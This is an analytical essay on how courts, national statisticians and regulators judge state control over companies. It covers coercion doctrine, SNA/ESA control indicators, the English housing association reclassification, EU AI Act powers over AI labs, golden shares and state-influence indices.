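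In *NRA v. Vullo*, the NRA, a gun-rights group, alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had offered to go easy on an insurer's unrelated violations if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this, if true, was unconstitutional coercion. Courts can consider an official's tone, her power over the company, whether the company took her words as a threat, and whether she mentioned consequences. Vullo's power over insurers mattered because the same request would have been easier to refuse if it came from an official without that power.

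The group in *Vullo* sued the official, so it did not have to show that the insurer had become part of the government. Anyone suing the insurer would have to meet the harder standard in *Blum*. *Murthy* shows that even a long record of contacts between officials and a company may not reveal what the company would have done on its own.

### What each test makes the claimant prove

| Test | Who must prove it | What they must prove |
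|---|---|---|
| Separate rate | The exporter | The government does not control its export activities, in law or in fact |
| Public body | The authority imposing the duty | The company has or exercises governmental authority |
| Entrustment or direction | The authority imposing the duty | The government gave a private body the task, or used authority over it |
| *Stardust Marine* | The European Commission | Public authorities were involved in the particular measure |
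| Effective control | The state bringing the claim | The other state directed the operation in which the wrong occurred |
| Overall control | The prosecution in *Tadić* | The state supported an organised group and helped to plan its general activity |
| *Blum* | The person suing | The government coerced or strongly encouraged the particular choice |
| *Vullo* | The person suing | An official used threats or inducements to suppress speech through a private company |

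If there were no record of the minister's call about the shipyard, these tests could lead to opposite results on the same facts. An exporter that was 80% state-owned, like the bank, would be refused a separate rate even if no one mentioned the call. The European Commission could still win by pointing to the terms of the loan. A claimant who had to prove effective control or coercion would probably lose.

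## Can regulation alone amount to control?

Every company must obey laws, and most of the tests described so far don't count that duty as control. National statisticians can set it aside less easily, because they must classify each organisation as public or private, and the debts of those they classify as public count toward public sector debt. If a private organisation needs official permission for its main decisions, they have to decide whether that makes it public.

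### The eight indicators

Statisticians around the world follow the System of National Accounts (SNA), which the United Nations publishes. EU countries use a more detailed, legally binding version, ESA 2010, set out in the European Parliament and Council's *European System of National and Regional Accounts in the European Union* (2013). In both, a government controls a company if it can determine the company's general policy. Under the SNA, that means the main financial and operating policies behind the company's strategic goals. The government doesn't have to run daily operations or make technical judgments.

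Paragraph 4.80 of the 2008 SNA lists eight indicators of government control, and ESA 2010 has a version of each.

| Indicator | SNA 2008 | ESA 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of the votes | Normally control | Enough alone |
| Power over the board | Likely control if the government can appoint or remove a majority; a veto over nominees can count | Enough alone, including a veto over a majority |
| Power over key personnel | May be decisive if control of the board is weak | Weighs more if those people in effect set policy |
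| Power over key committees | A public majority could be control | Enough alone if the committees set key parts of policy |
| Golden shares and options | Not control in themselves; count if they let the government set general policy in present circumstances | Reserve powers count only if they influence current policy |
| Regulation | Could be control if it dictates how the business is run | Is control if it dictates general policy |
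| Dominant customer | Clear scope for control if all sales go to the public sector | Same, but even potential private customers count against control |
| Government lending | May be control if the terms are stricter than a bank's, or if only the government would lend | Similar; needing permission to borrow also counts |

ESA 2010 adds a catch-all indicator for other statutory or constitutional powers, such as the power to approve an organisation's budget or stop it from dissolving itself. When no single indicator is decisive, statisticians judge the indicators together.

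The latest revision, the United Nations' *System of National Accounts 2025* (2025), keeps the basic framework of 2008. A United Nations draft of its chapter on control repeats all eight indicators almost word for word. For private owners, the draft's only test is who has more than half of the votes. It applies the longer list only to governments, which seems sensible because a private shareholder cannot pass laws.

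### Tight regulation, large customers and strict lenders

Both standards presume that regulation is not control. Under the SNA, laws that apply to a whole industry do not amount to control of the firms in it, and a regulator can set a company's prices without taking over its general policy. The exception is regulation so tight that it leaves the company little to decide. Neither standard explains how to measure tightness.

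The SNA also treats a company's choice to enter a highly regulated industry, or to stay in one, as a sign of independence. This argument is persuasive for a firm that knew the rules when it started, but much weaker for one that built its business before the rules existed, because its only alternative to accepting them may be to close.

The customer indicator has a high threshold. Suppose an AI lab sells 90% of its services to its government and 10% to private firms. Losing the government's business might ruin the lab, so it has good reason to comply with the government's requests. Yet the private customers would usually be enough for statisticians to call the lab independent. The SNA would imply public control if the government stopped the lab from seeking other customers, for example by classifying its only model and so making the state its only lawful buyer.

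Statisticians compare the government's terms for a loan with what a bank would ask of a healthy borrower. Suppose a government guarantees a loan for a lab's new data centre. A bank might require yearly accounts and a limit on further debt. If the government also demanded a say over which models the lab trains there, that would be an indicator of control. A rescue loan is likely to be an indicator too, because a company usually seeks one when nobody else will lend.

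### How English housing associations became public

England had about 1,500 registered providers of social housing. Nearly all were known as housing associations, and all but a few were non-profit. On 30 October 2015 the Office for National Statistics (ONS) reclassified all of them as part of the public sector, although the government had not bought any of them.

The ONS's *Classification announcement* (2015) explains this decision. The ONS first found that the regulator, the Homes and Communities Agency, was part of central government, partly because ministers could appoint and remove its whole board. The regulator's powers over the associations were therefore the government's powers. The ONS then cited five of these powers, all from the Housing and Regeneration Act 2008. The last column rates each power on the scale used for AI labs, where 3 is a veto and 4 is a command.

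| Power | Sections of the Act | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Consent to the disposal of social housing, with conditions | 172–178 | 3 |
| Directing how an association uses the proceeds | 177–178 | 4 |
| Consent to disposals after an association leaves the register | 186 | 3 |
| Consent to voluntary winding-up, dissolution and restructuring | 160–166 | 3 |
| Appointing managers and officers | 151–157, 246–252, 261(3) and 269 | 4 |

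The ONS matched all five powers to indicators about special regulations and the legal provisions that govern a body, and also matched the last power to the indicator on key personnel. It did not explicitly find that regulation dictated the associations' general policy, so the case is only an indirect precedent for that phrase.

The associations charged prices high enough to affect supply and demand, so they became public corporations rather than part of the government itself. The OBR's *Social housing decision increases public sector net debt* notes that their debt still entered the headline measure of public sector net debt. The ONS gave a very approximate estimate of the increase, £60 billion. It first dated the change to July 2008, when the Act came into force, but moved the date back to July 1996 after a further review in September 2016. Statisticians had therefore classified the associations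 as private for nearly two decades when their own rules made them public.

The communities secretary, Greg Clark (2015), told Parliament that this was "purely a statistical change". The government had no plans for new controls on the associations' spending or borrowing, according to the copy of his statement in NCH Bulletin (2015).

### How they became private again

The government then gave up some of its powers. The Housing and Planning Act 2016 removed the consents, and Cornerstone Barristers' *Reducing Regulations of Social Housing* describes the deregulation as mainly a response to the ONS decision. But local councils still had seats on some associations' boards or could block certain decisions. Many of these associations had taken over the councils' own housing.

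Further regulations limited councils to 24% of board seats. Before these became law, the ONS had told the Treasury in a letter that the remaining influence of central and local government would no longer amount to control. Social Housing's *English housing associations and their £63.5bn of debt ‘provisionally’ reclassified* (2017) quotes the letter.

The regulations cleared Parliament on 15 November 2017, and the housing associations became private again the next day. Ashby (2017), who chaired the regulator's committee, told the associations' chairs in *ONS reclassification of the housing association sector* that the regulations had removed "the last element of public sector control".

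Ministers said in 2015 that reclassification made no material difference to the associations. *ONS to reclassify housing associations as private sector bodies* (Johnstone, 2017) reports that in 2017 Sajid Javid, by then communities secretary, predicted "far-reaching" results from reversing it. Both statements could be true, because the first change altered only a label, while the second followed real deregulation. But Johnstone also reports that the government deregulated to try to get the debt off its books. A government that knows how control is tested can therefore give up just enough power to have a body classified as private.

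Other areas of law did not follow the ONS's classification. Nearly Legal's *Re-classifying housing associations* (2017) describes a case in which a judge heard that the ONS had classed associations as public but still treated a decision by one of them, Peabody, as private. After the ONS reversed its classification, the law firm Trowers & Hamlins advised associations to keep following the EU's public procurement rules, which had their own test for which bodies they covered.

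### Which powers tipped the decision

The 2015 announcement doesn't rank the five powers, and the government changed several things before the ONS looked again. So nobody can say that any one power would have been enough on its own.

The powers the government kept are more informative. It still controlled how associations set rents, and an association that sold social homes still had to repay the grant it had received for them, according to Bevan Brittan's *Housing associations return to the private sector*. Rent is a landlord's main income, so control over rents was a large power to keep. That the government kept it fits the SNA's position that a regulator can set prices without controlling a company.

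The government mostly gave up the right to decide individual cases, such as whether an association could sell particular homes or merge with a neighbouring association. These consents probably mattered more than the rent rules, because an association could still make its own plans under a rent formula but could not know in advance whether the government would consent.

The limit on council seats also seems to have mattered, although none of the five powers in the original announcement belonged to a council. This is probably because statisticians add together the influence of all public bodies. A council's blocking vote might have had little effect alone but still made the difference when combined with other powers.

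Several of these powers would be weak evidence of control under company or merger law. A veto over winding-up, for example, is normally only a protective right. The veto over disposals is different, because selling some homes to pay for others can be part of a landlord's ordinary business. When the state could also direct how an association spent the proceeds, it had some influence over the association's investment plans.

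The ONS based its decision on legislation alone, and its announcement gives no example of the regulator refusing a sale or appointing a manager. The lack of examples is a small weakness for the consents, since an association had to ask each time and would have planned around the likely answer. It matters more for the power to appoint managers, which a regulator might use only when an association was in trouble. ESA 2010 disregards the reserve powers in a golden share if they do not influence current policy, and it is unclear why a reserve power in a statute should count for more.

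### The European Commission's powers over AI models

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, including the frontier labs. The European Commission alone enforces these duties, through its AI Office, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. National authorities enforce most of the rest of the Act.

The duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. Shortly before that date, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The text as of 27 July 2026 keeps the three main powers over models.

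The first, level 1 on the scale, is to demand information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, officials can request a provider's documentation on a model, and must state a legal basis, a purpose and a deadline.

The second power is to test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* allows officials to evaluate it, or appoint independent experts to do so, to check compliance or investigate systemic risks. Systemic risks are dangers from the most capable models that could cause serious harm across the EU. Officials can request access to the model through a software connection, or to its source code. This is still level 1, although officials can learn things from an evaluation that the company doesn't know.

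The third power can change what the company does. Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, officials can request that a provider:

- comply with its duties under the Act
- reduce a systemic risk, if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern"
- restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it

The Act calls these measures "requests", but they are effectively orders, because the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing. All of them must be "necessary and appropriate", but the passage on withdrawal does not repeat the requirement of a serious concern.

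The Commission's power to withdraw a model is a level 3 control, a veto over deployment, within the EU. Unlike a drug maker in the US, a lab doesn't need advance approval to release its product. The Act gives the Commission no comparable veto over training a model for use outside the EU, and no power to appoint or dismiss a lab's managers.

These powers would not lead any statistician to put a lab in the public sector. The Commission is not part of any member state's government, and national accounts assess control only over organisations resident in the country. But we can ask whether statisticians would classify a lab as public if its home government had the same powers.

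The only indicators that could apply are tight regulation and ESA's catch-all for statutory powers. The power to demand information meets neither. An order to withdraw one model wouldn't meet them either if the company had many products, because the company would still set its own general policy. If a lab earned most of its money from that model, the order could disrupt its plans for the whole year, but the lab would still decide what to do next.

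### General rules and decisions about one firm

The Act applies equally to every provider in the same position, which is arguably enough to show that it isn't control. On this view, general rules never amount to control, however strict. The SNA comes close to this position, which has the advantage of drawing a clear line.

The housing case counts against the word "never", because the 2008 Act also applied to a whole class of organisations, and the ONS reclassified all of them together. A defender of the position could reply, seemingly correctly, that each consent under this general statute was a decision about one association. But then a general law can create control by giving officials enough decisions of this kind. A general rule also offers less protection when very few firms fall under it. If a law applies only to models above a certain size and three companies build them, legislators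 may know exactly which firms they are regulating.

A state with discretion to approve or refuse a company's decisions case by case does not always control that company, although the housing consents support the view that it does. The FDA decides on each new drug separately, yet drug makers still choose which diseases to work on, how much to invest and whom to employ. English housing associations left the public sector with the reversal, even though the regulator still required each of them to meet its standard on governance and financial viability.

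A better test combines how freely officials can refuse consent with how many of the company's main decisions require it. An agency that can refuse only on stated safety grounds has less control than one that can refuse for any reason. Competition law similarly doesn't count a state's public powers as control unless their aim or effect is to give it decisive influence. The housing regulator had consent powers over the sale of assets, the use of the proceeds and the association's existence, and it could also appoint managers.

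| | Housing associations before deregulation | AI labs under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Permission needed in advance | For disposals, restructuring and voluntary winding-up | Not for releasing a model |
| State can direct spending | Yes, for disposal proceeds | Only indirectly, through the cost of safeguards |
| State can appoint managers | Yes | No |
| Leaving the regime | Consent still needed for some disposals | A lab can stop offering its models in the EU |

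On these facts, the Commission's powers are much weaker than those in the housing case. A review that a model had to pass before release, which is the point at issue with the American release review, would be closer to the housing consents if officials had wide discretion to refuse. The review would still cover only one of the five decisions, unless officials used it to win concessions on the others.

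The AI Act may offer a route to such concessions. Before requesting a measure, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, the Commission can make them binding (ai-act-law.eu reproduces part of the provision). A lab facing a possible recall might offer substantial commitments, such as staged releases or limits on who can use a model. The resulting rules would apply only to that lab. If they grew to cover most of its plans for new models, the fact that the Act applies equally to all providers would be weak evidence that the lab was still independent.

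## How much control do golden shares and government stakes give, and can it be scored?

A government that wants power over a particular company can take special rights in the company's charter or buy its shares. The United States took special rights at U.S. Steel in June 2025 and bought shares in Intel that August. It gained much more power over U.S. Steel, where its share earns nothing, than over Intel, where it became the largest shareholder.

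### U.S. Steel's golden share

Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel for nearly $15 billion on 18 June 2025. As a condition of the deal, U.S. Steel gave the U.S. government one share of Class G preferred stock (G for gold). Nobody can sell or transfer the share, and it brings no economic benefit, according to the law firm Cravath. But U.S. Steel cannot take certain actions without consent from the President or someone he names. The Deep Dive's *US Steel Charter Gives Trump Personal Veto Power, Not Government ‘Golden Share’* reports that the charter voids any such action taken without consent. That is stronger than an ordinary contractual promise, which a company can sometimes break if it pays damages.

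The table combines the charter's terms with the lists that U.S. Steel and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave in June 2025. Weil's *Presidential Action Regarding Nippon Steel Establishes Two New Significant CFIUS Precedents* quotes the company's list and notes that the security agreement behind the golden share is not public.

| Action that needs consent | Closest of the five decisions |
|---|---|
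| Reducing, waiving or delaying $14 billion of promised investment | What to build |
| Closing or idling plants before set dates, except for normal temporary idling | What to build |
| Moving production or jobs abroad | What to build, and partly whom to hire |
| Some decisions on trade, labour and foreign sourcing | Partly whom to hire |
| Making a material purchase of a competing American business | None |
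| Merging with another company | Sale of the company |
| Changing the name, leaving Pittsburgh or moving the legal home abroad | None |

The vetoes over a merger and a move abroad look like ordinary protective rights, but those over plants and investment seem to go further because they cover decisions a steelmaker makes in the normal course of business. Closing a production facility is also on the CFIUS list of important matters, so a foreign investor with the same veto would probably count as controlling U.S. Steel.

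The government can also appoint and remove one director, whom Holland & Knight (2025) describe as independent. In November 2025, President Trump appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to this seat and named William Kimmitt, an under secretary in the same department, to exercise powers under the golden share (*Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, 2025). Unless Trump decides otherwise, each keeps his role only while he works for the government. Shapiro may therefore be independent of Nippon Steel, but hardly of the government. One director cannot outvote the rest of the board, but he can see its papers and learn of its plans early.

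The charter names Trump as the person whose consent the company needs while he is President. The Treasury and Commerce departments take over once he leaves office, according to The Deep Dive. S&P Global quotes David Plotinsky, a former Justice Department official who worked on foreign investment reviews, as saying it is "not normal" for the government to get shares in companies it reviews.

### What happened at Granite City

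The government threatened to use the golden share within three months. In September 2025, U.S. Steel planned to stop processing steel slabs at its plant in Granite City, Illinois, while still paying the roughly 800 workers. Lutnick told the chief executive that Trump would use the golden share to prevent this, and the company dropped the plan. Fortune (2025) described the episode as another development in "the government’s control over private industrial decisions".

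On the scale used for AI labs, a veto is level 3 because the company can still abandon a project that the state won't approve. At Granite City, however, stopping work required approval. A veto over stopping something is close to a command to continue, so the government's power over existing plants is nearer to level 4, at least until the dates in the charter pass. The equivalent for an AI lab would be a government right to stop it from retiring a model.

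The threat was enough, so the government didn't have to formally refuse. That makes it harder to tell how much the golden share contributed. U.S. Steel also benefits from steel tariffs, which the President can change, and it might have given way to a determined administration without a golden share. But the share gave the government a clear legal basis for its threat, and the company would have had trouble arguing that the government had no say over the plant.

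### Golden shares that nobody uses

Most golden shares have no episode like Granite City, so it is hard to tell whether they have any effect. The best evidence comes from expired golden shares in Britain's privatised regional electricity companies, which had capped votes at 15%. Within two years of their expiry, buyers took over all but one of the twelve companies, according to a study by the consultancy Oxera that ECGI summarises. The shares had apparently deterred buyers without the government having to refuse them. But other conditions may have changed at the same time, and the evidence concerns who could own the companies, not how they ran their networks.

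In its rulings on Volkswagen, the EU's top court also treated special rights as restrictions on the movement of capital even if nobody had exercised them. The court gave 18 rulings on golden shares between 2000 and 2013 and upheld only two of the arrangements.

Many governments then abolished their golden shares, but Benjamin Werner, a political scientist, found in 2017 that they were more willing to do so when they could protect the same interest another way. France gave up its golden share in the oil company Elf Aquitaine but could still screen foreign investment in energy. Britain gave up its golden shares in water and electricity companies that already had strong regulators. Because governments kept some control by other means, counting golden shares would overstate how much they gave up.

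A golden share can also cover only part of a company. In 2025, the Australian shipbuilder Austal offered its government one with rights to information and vetoes over the subsidiary that builds warships. The government has an option to buy if control of the company changes. An AI lab could offer similar rights over a unit that does classified work and exclude its consumer products.

### Intel: a large stake and a promise

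In August 2025, the US government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in Intel for 9.9% of its shares. The money came from grants that Intel had won but not yet received. The government took no board seat and no special right to information, and it promised to vote as Intel's board recommended, with limited exceptions.

This promise leaves the government with little control, but its stake still makes it harder for other shareholders to overrule or replace the board. Suppose a company has 100 possible votes. Shareholders cast 70 of them on a proposal that the board opposes, including 10 that the government casts against it. The proposal's supporters then need more than 35 of the other 60 votes, or about 58%. If the government didn't vote, they would need just over half.

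The deal also gave the government a five-year warrant to buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share if Intel stopped owning at least 51% of its foundry business, which makes chips for other companies. If Intel's share price were well above $20, the warrant would make selling the foundry expensive for the other shareholders. The warrant is weaker than a veto because Intel could still sell, but it concerns what Intel builds, so it may give the government more control than its votes do.

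### Pirelli: choosing between shareholders

Italy gained influence over the tyre maker Pirelli without buying a share. Pirelli's largest shareholder was the Chinese state company Sinochem, with 37%. According to Milhaupt and colleagues, Chinese investment was welcome at first, but concern later grew that the United States would block Pirelli's tyres because their sensors collect data.

In June 2023, the Italian government used its golden power to give Camfin, the holding company of Pirelli's long-time boss Marco Tronchetti Provera, the sole right to nominate Pirelli's chief executive. It also required a four-fifths majority of the board for some strategic decisions. That means 12 votes on a board of 15, so a shareholder with four loyal directors can block these decisions even if the other 11 directors support them.

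This eventually affected Pirelli's accounts. In April 2025, its board concluded, over the opposition of Sinochem's directors, that Sinochem no longer controlled the company under IFRS 10, although it still held 37%. The Italian government had decided which shareholder would run Pirelli, but it didn't become the controller under that test either, because it had no returns from the company and did not run it itself.

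### What would a 5% stake in an AI lab decide?

President Trump spoke about government stakes in AI labs in June 2026, and news outlets reported in July that OpenAI had discussed a 5% stake. An ordinary stake of that size would give the government no direct power over any of the five decisions, because a company's board and managers make them.

A 5% government stake in OpenAI would bring a few rights. Any shareholder in a Delaware company can ask to inspect certain records if it has a proper purpose, which is a weak level 1 power. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, and Delaware lets holders of at least 2% of such a company sue its directors for failing to balance profit against its public purpose. The government could therefore sue alone. Courts give directors wide discretion over that balance, so the threat of a lawsuit would probably matter more than the likely verdict.

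A government's votes from a 5% stake in OpenAI would seldom be decisive. Under the company's October 2025 restructuring, the OpenAI Foundation appoints and removes the directors, so an ordinary 5% holder could not change the board. Microsoft and the Foundation then held about 53% of the company between them. If every share carried one vote, they could have approved a merger together, and the government's votes would have mattered only if those two disagreed or did not vote.

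A deal could limit even this influence in several ways:

- The government could take shares without votes, as it mostly did when it rescued banks in 2008. Those shares let it elect two directors if a bank missed six quarterly dividends, so its control could grow when the bank was in trouble.
- It could follow the board's recommendation, as at Intel, which strengthens the managers.
- It could split its votes in the same proportions as the other shareholders, so that they would not change which side won an ordinary vote.
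- It could vote only on certain subjects. After the 2009 bankruptcy of General Motors, the government held about 60% of the new company but said it would vote only on core matters such as directors and major transactions.

The General Motors promise left the government with the power to choose the board, which is a majority holder's main power. To judge a cap on votes, we therefore need to know which votes it covers. None of these limits would affect the government's other powers over a lab, such as refusing to buy from it. A 5% stake with vetoes like those at U.S. Steel would give far more control than 20% of Intel on the existing terms.

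### The State Influence Index

Because the percentage of shares is a poor measure of state control, Becht and colleagues built the State Influence Index, which measures what governments can formally do inside defence companies. It combines the state's voting power, devices that enhance its votes, its rights to appoint directors, and its vetoes into a score from 0 to 100. The sample comes from the lists of the 100 largest arms companies that SIPRI, a Swedish research institute, published for 2022 to 2024. Becht and colleagues used a large language model to extract governance details from annual reports and did some of the coding by hand.

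| Company | State's share of equity | State Influence Index |
|---|---|---|
| Thales (France) | 26.6% | 75 |
| Safran (France) | 11.6% | 75 |
| Airbus (France, Germany and Spain) | 25.7% | 66.7 |
| Leonardo (Italy) | 30.2% | 50 |
| Dassault Aviation (France) | 0% | 45.8 |
| BAE Systems (Britain) | 0% | 33.3 |
| QinetiQ (Britain) | 0% | 31.3 |
| Hensoldt (Germany) | 25.1% | 20 |
| Rolls-Royce (Britain) | 0% | 4.2 |
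| Lockheed Martin (United States) | 0% | About 0 |

Germany's stake in Hensoldt is more than twice as large as France's in Safran, yet Safran scores almost four times as high. French companies give extra votes to long-held shares, which raises the state's 11.6% stake in Safran to 18.2% of the votes. That is still a small minority, so other rights must account for much of the score. In the French model, those rights can include directors appointed by a minister, a government commissioner, and a veto over the sale of strategic assets.

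The index is a clear improvement on counting shares, and anyone can check its evidence because it comes from companies' published annual reports. But relying on those reports means the index can miss rights a government holds under a confidential agreement that the report barely mentions, as could happen with a deal like the one at U.S. Steel.

Some scores are also hard to interpret. Airbus's score of 66.7 covers three governments that coordinate through a shareholders' agreement. France and Germany each own just under 11% of the company, and Spain owns about 4%. If they disagree, none of them has as much influence as the score suggests. A measure of one state's control would have to score each government separately.

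Dassault Aviation's score of 45.8 is more puzzling. France has leverage over the company through orders, export licences and regulatory approvals, but the United States has the same kinds of leverage over Lockheed Martin, which scores about zero. The difference makes sense if France has some formal right over Dassault that the United States lacks over Lockheed. If Dassault's score reflects procurement and licences instead, the index treats the two companies inconsistently.

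### Promises not to interfere

Becht and colleagues also built a State Restraint Index, which measures voluntary limits on a state's influence. European companies that score high on the first index tend to score high on this one too. Airbus, for example, scores 66.7 for influence and 65 for restraint.

The researchers think this pattern fits a government that wants private investors' money. Investors may refuse to buy shares in a company if the state could use its rights to put politics ahead of profits, so the state gains by limiting those rights. Intel is a good example from outside the defence study, because the government bought a large stake and gave up most of its freedom to vote those shares.

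Subtracting the restraint score from the influence score would be a mistake, because restraint offsets influence only if it covers the same decision and the state can't easily withdraw it. Airbus would end up with 1.7, hardly more than Lockheed Martin, even though a limit on how the three governments vote their shares would not weaken their influence over a sensitive defence subsidiary.

### Why American contractors score near zero

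RTX, General Dynamics and Boeing score about zero, like Lockheed Martin, because the index measures only formal rights inside a company. It leaves out the government's orders, export licences and security clearances.

Becht and colleagues think that a state's rights inside a company matter most when the company operates abroad, where the state's regulators have no authority. A government that can regulate a company at home and is also its main customer needs a golden share less.

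American policy towards foreign-owned contractors supports this. BAE Systems' American subsidiary works under a special security agreement and has outside directors, although the American government owns no shares in the British parent. The government sought these formal safeguards because the subsidiary's owner was foreign. Similarly, Washington obtained its golden share in U.S. Steel only when a Japanese company wanted to buy the firm.

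Intel and L3Harris fit less well, because both are American companies that the government could already regulate and buy from. It still took stakes in Intel in 2025 and in L3Harris's missile business in 2026. Governments evidently take stakes for other reasons too, such as financing a factory or sharing in its profits. Both deals came after the years covered by the index, so the study's finding that the United States has no ownership may already be out of date for defence.

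The index alone cannot test the researchers' explanation. If regulation and formal rights are substitutes, heavily regulated companies should score lower, other things being equal. Checking this would require a separate measure of regulation and government purchasing, using data such as the government's share of each company's sales and the proportion of its products that need an export licence. Assessing AI labs would require the same measure, because a lab whose government had no shares or charter rights would score very low on an index of formal rights, however many of its releases officials could block.

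### Asking companies who decides

Another way to measure control is to ask people inside the company. In surveys, companies listed on China's stock market reported who held power over each of dozens of decisions. The answers could show influence by a body with no shares, such as a firm's Communist Party committee. Eric Chang and Sonia Wong drew on such surveys in *Political Control and Performance in China's Listed Firms* (2004), as did Wong, Sonja Opper and Ruyin Hu in *Shareholding Structure, Depoliticization and Firm Performance* (2004).

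Surveying a company's managers comes closer to measuring real authority than reading its charter. A manager at Lockheed Martin could report that the Pentagon decides when an aircraft is ready, although the company's charter does not give it that right. A survey can also reveal that a government with strong formal rights leaves nearly everything to the managers.

But companies may have reasons to slant their answers. A Chinese exporter that wants a separate anti-dumping rate has to deny that the state controls its exports, and OpenAI changed its account of Microsoft's influence during the British merger investigation. Managers may also not notice influence they take for granted. If they never propose a project because they expect officials to reject it, they could honestly answer that they choose their own projects. Asking several people separately would help, as would asking about particular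 events, because "Who could have stopped your last release?" is harder to answer vaguely than "Who controls releases?"

### How an average hides a veto

An index and a survey both produce many separate facts, and averaging them can hide how much control a state has over each decision. Suppose a state has a veto over when one AI lab deploys its models but no power over the other four decisions. At a second lab, the state has no veto, but the lab must tell it about all five decisions.

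| Decision | First lab | Second lab |
|---|---|---|
| What to build | 0 | 1 |
| When to deploy | 3 | 1 |
| Whom to sell to | 0 | 1 |
| Whom to hire | 0 | 1 |
| What to publish | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Average as a score out of 100 | 15 | 25 |

The second lab scores higher, even though the state cannot stop it from doing anything but can keep every new model from the first lab off the market. One problem is that the levels are only a ranking, while an average treats the steps between them as equal. If a veto counted for six points, the first lab would average 1.2 and score higher. Nobody has measured how many reports a veto is worth, so the order of the two labs depends on an arbitrary choice of points.

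Different weights would not solve the whole problem, because some decisions depend on each other. A lab earns money from selling access to a model only if it builds the model, deploys it and finds customers. A state that can block any one of these steps can block the income, and gains little from being able to block the other two. For linked decisions like these, the highest level describes the state's power better than the average.

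Scoring only the highest level of power can also mislead. The US government can veto a change to U.S. Steel's name, and this method would count that as much as a veto over the company's investments. The scorer has to judge which decisions matter before choosing how to combine the scores.

The British government's special share in Rolls-Royce covers only the company's nuclear assets, and the group as a whole scores 4.2 on an existing index. That score fairly describes the government's influence over a company that mostly makes aircraft engines, but it would mislead someone who wanted to know whether Britain could stop the sale of the nuclear business. That reader would need to see the veto listed separately.

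## How can a state control a firm without any formal right over it?

An index of formal rights can overstate or understate a government's control over a company. It overstates control when officials know too little to use a veto the government holds, and understates it when the government gets what it wants from a company over which it has no recognised right. Economists call the legal right to decide "formal authority" and actual power over the outcome "real authority".

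### When a veto is empty

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the right to choose a project and a subordinate who looks for projects and recommends one. At first, neither knows what the projects are worth. The superior finds out with probability E and the subordinate with probability e, and each can raise their own probability by putting in more effort.

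If the superior is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, she approves whatever he proposes, because his favourite usually does her some good and she might choose something worse on her own. If neither is informed, no project goes ahead. The subordinate has no right to decide, but in effect he does so whenever only he is informed, which happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E and e are the probabilities that the superior and the subordinate are informed.

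Suppose a government gives an agency the right to make the final decision on a lab's releases. The agency understands only one in ten releases well enough to form its own view, while the lab understands nine in ten. The first row of the table shows who decides in this case. In the second row, the agency has hired better testers and understands six in ten.

| | E | e | Agency decides | Lab decides | Nothing goes ahead |
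|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few experts | 0.1 | 0.9 | 10% | 81% | 9% |
| Better testers | 0.6 | 0.9 | 60% | 36% | 4% |
| Better testers, and the lab tries less hard | 0.6 | 0.4 | 60% | 16% | 24% |

The new testers move most of the decisions from the lab to the agency without any change in the law. The third row shows that the lab also makes less effort, and more projects come to nothing. The lab's knowledge gets the lab its way only when the agency is uninformed, which has probability 1 − E. An extra unit of effort is therefore worth (1 − E)b to the lab, where b is the value of getting its way. If the burden of that unit is b times e, where e is the lab's effort, the lab stops at e = 1 − E. Better testers raise E from 0.1 to 0.6, so the lab's effort falls from 0.9 to 0.4.

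These figures probably overstate the agency's control, because the superior in the model can choose any project, while an agency with only a veto can block the lab's choice but not pick a different project.

But a veto can give real authority even to someone who knows little about what she is approving. Aghion and Tirole note that a superior rubber-stamps a subordinate's project only if she prefers it to no project. If one of the possible projects would do her serious harm, she can refuse them all until he gives her verifiable evidence that his isn't the harmful one. Frances Kelsey used the FDA's power in much this way when she kept asking for more data on thalidomide. An agency that fears a disaster more than a delay can therefore have real authority even with few experts, while one under pressure to approve quickly may have very little.

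Real authority also moves to the subordinate when the superior oversees too many people or has to decide quickly. The shorter a product's life, the less time the superior can spend checking it. An agency seems likely to face both conditions if it has a small staff and oversees several labs that release models every few months. A subordinate whose aims differ from his superior's may also withhold information that would help her overrule him. The power to demand information is therefore more valuable than its place at level 1 suggests, because the effectiveness of a level 3 veto can depend on it.

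### Dependence, threats and requests

In the model, real authority comes from knowing more. A state can also get it from its power to help or hurt a company in some other matter.

Suppose a ministry asks a lab to drop a foreign customer worth £20 million a year. The ministry has no right to demand this, but it decides whether to renew the licence for the lab's data centre, which is worth £200 million a year. If the lab thinks there is a one in four chance that refusing would cost it the licence, the expected cost of refusing is £50 million a year, so it drops the customer. It would refuse only if it put the chance below one in ten. The ministry can therefore get its way without withholding the licence, and perhaps without mentioning it.

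A threat that works this well leaves almost no record, so anyone looking for this kind of control has to find indirect evidence.

| Source of power | What would show that it exists | What would show that it changed a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The state's share of sales, and how long the company would need to replace them | The company drops a profitable product before a contract comes up for renewal |
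| Licences | How many activities need one, and how freely officials can refuse | Concessions on unrelated matters while an application is pending |
| Electricity | The share of supply that officials control or must approve | A data centre moves or shrinks after officials object |
| Chips | The share from suppliers the state can direct, and the company's stocks | The company cancels orders after official advice |
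| Unexecuted threats | An official with power over the company names a consequence | The company reverses a plan it had already announced |
| Requests | What happened to companies that said no | Quick compliance at a cost the company had no other reason to bear |

The middle column measures only what a state could do. Changes in a company's dependence are better evidence than the level of dependence, because they show whether the company behaves differently once it has alternatives. For example, Microsoft's hold over OpenAI weakened when OpenAI could buy computing power elsewhere. The threat over U.S. Steel's Granite City plant is unusually well documented. How much pressure a request puts on a company depends largely on the official's other powers, which American courts also consider when deciding whether an official has coerced a company.

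### What ownership hides in China

China is the most studied case of a state that influences companies it doesn't own. Milhaupt and Zheng (2015) argue in *Beyond Ownership* that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies than its shares suggest, and more control over private ones.

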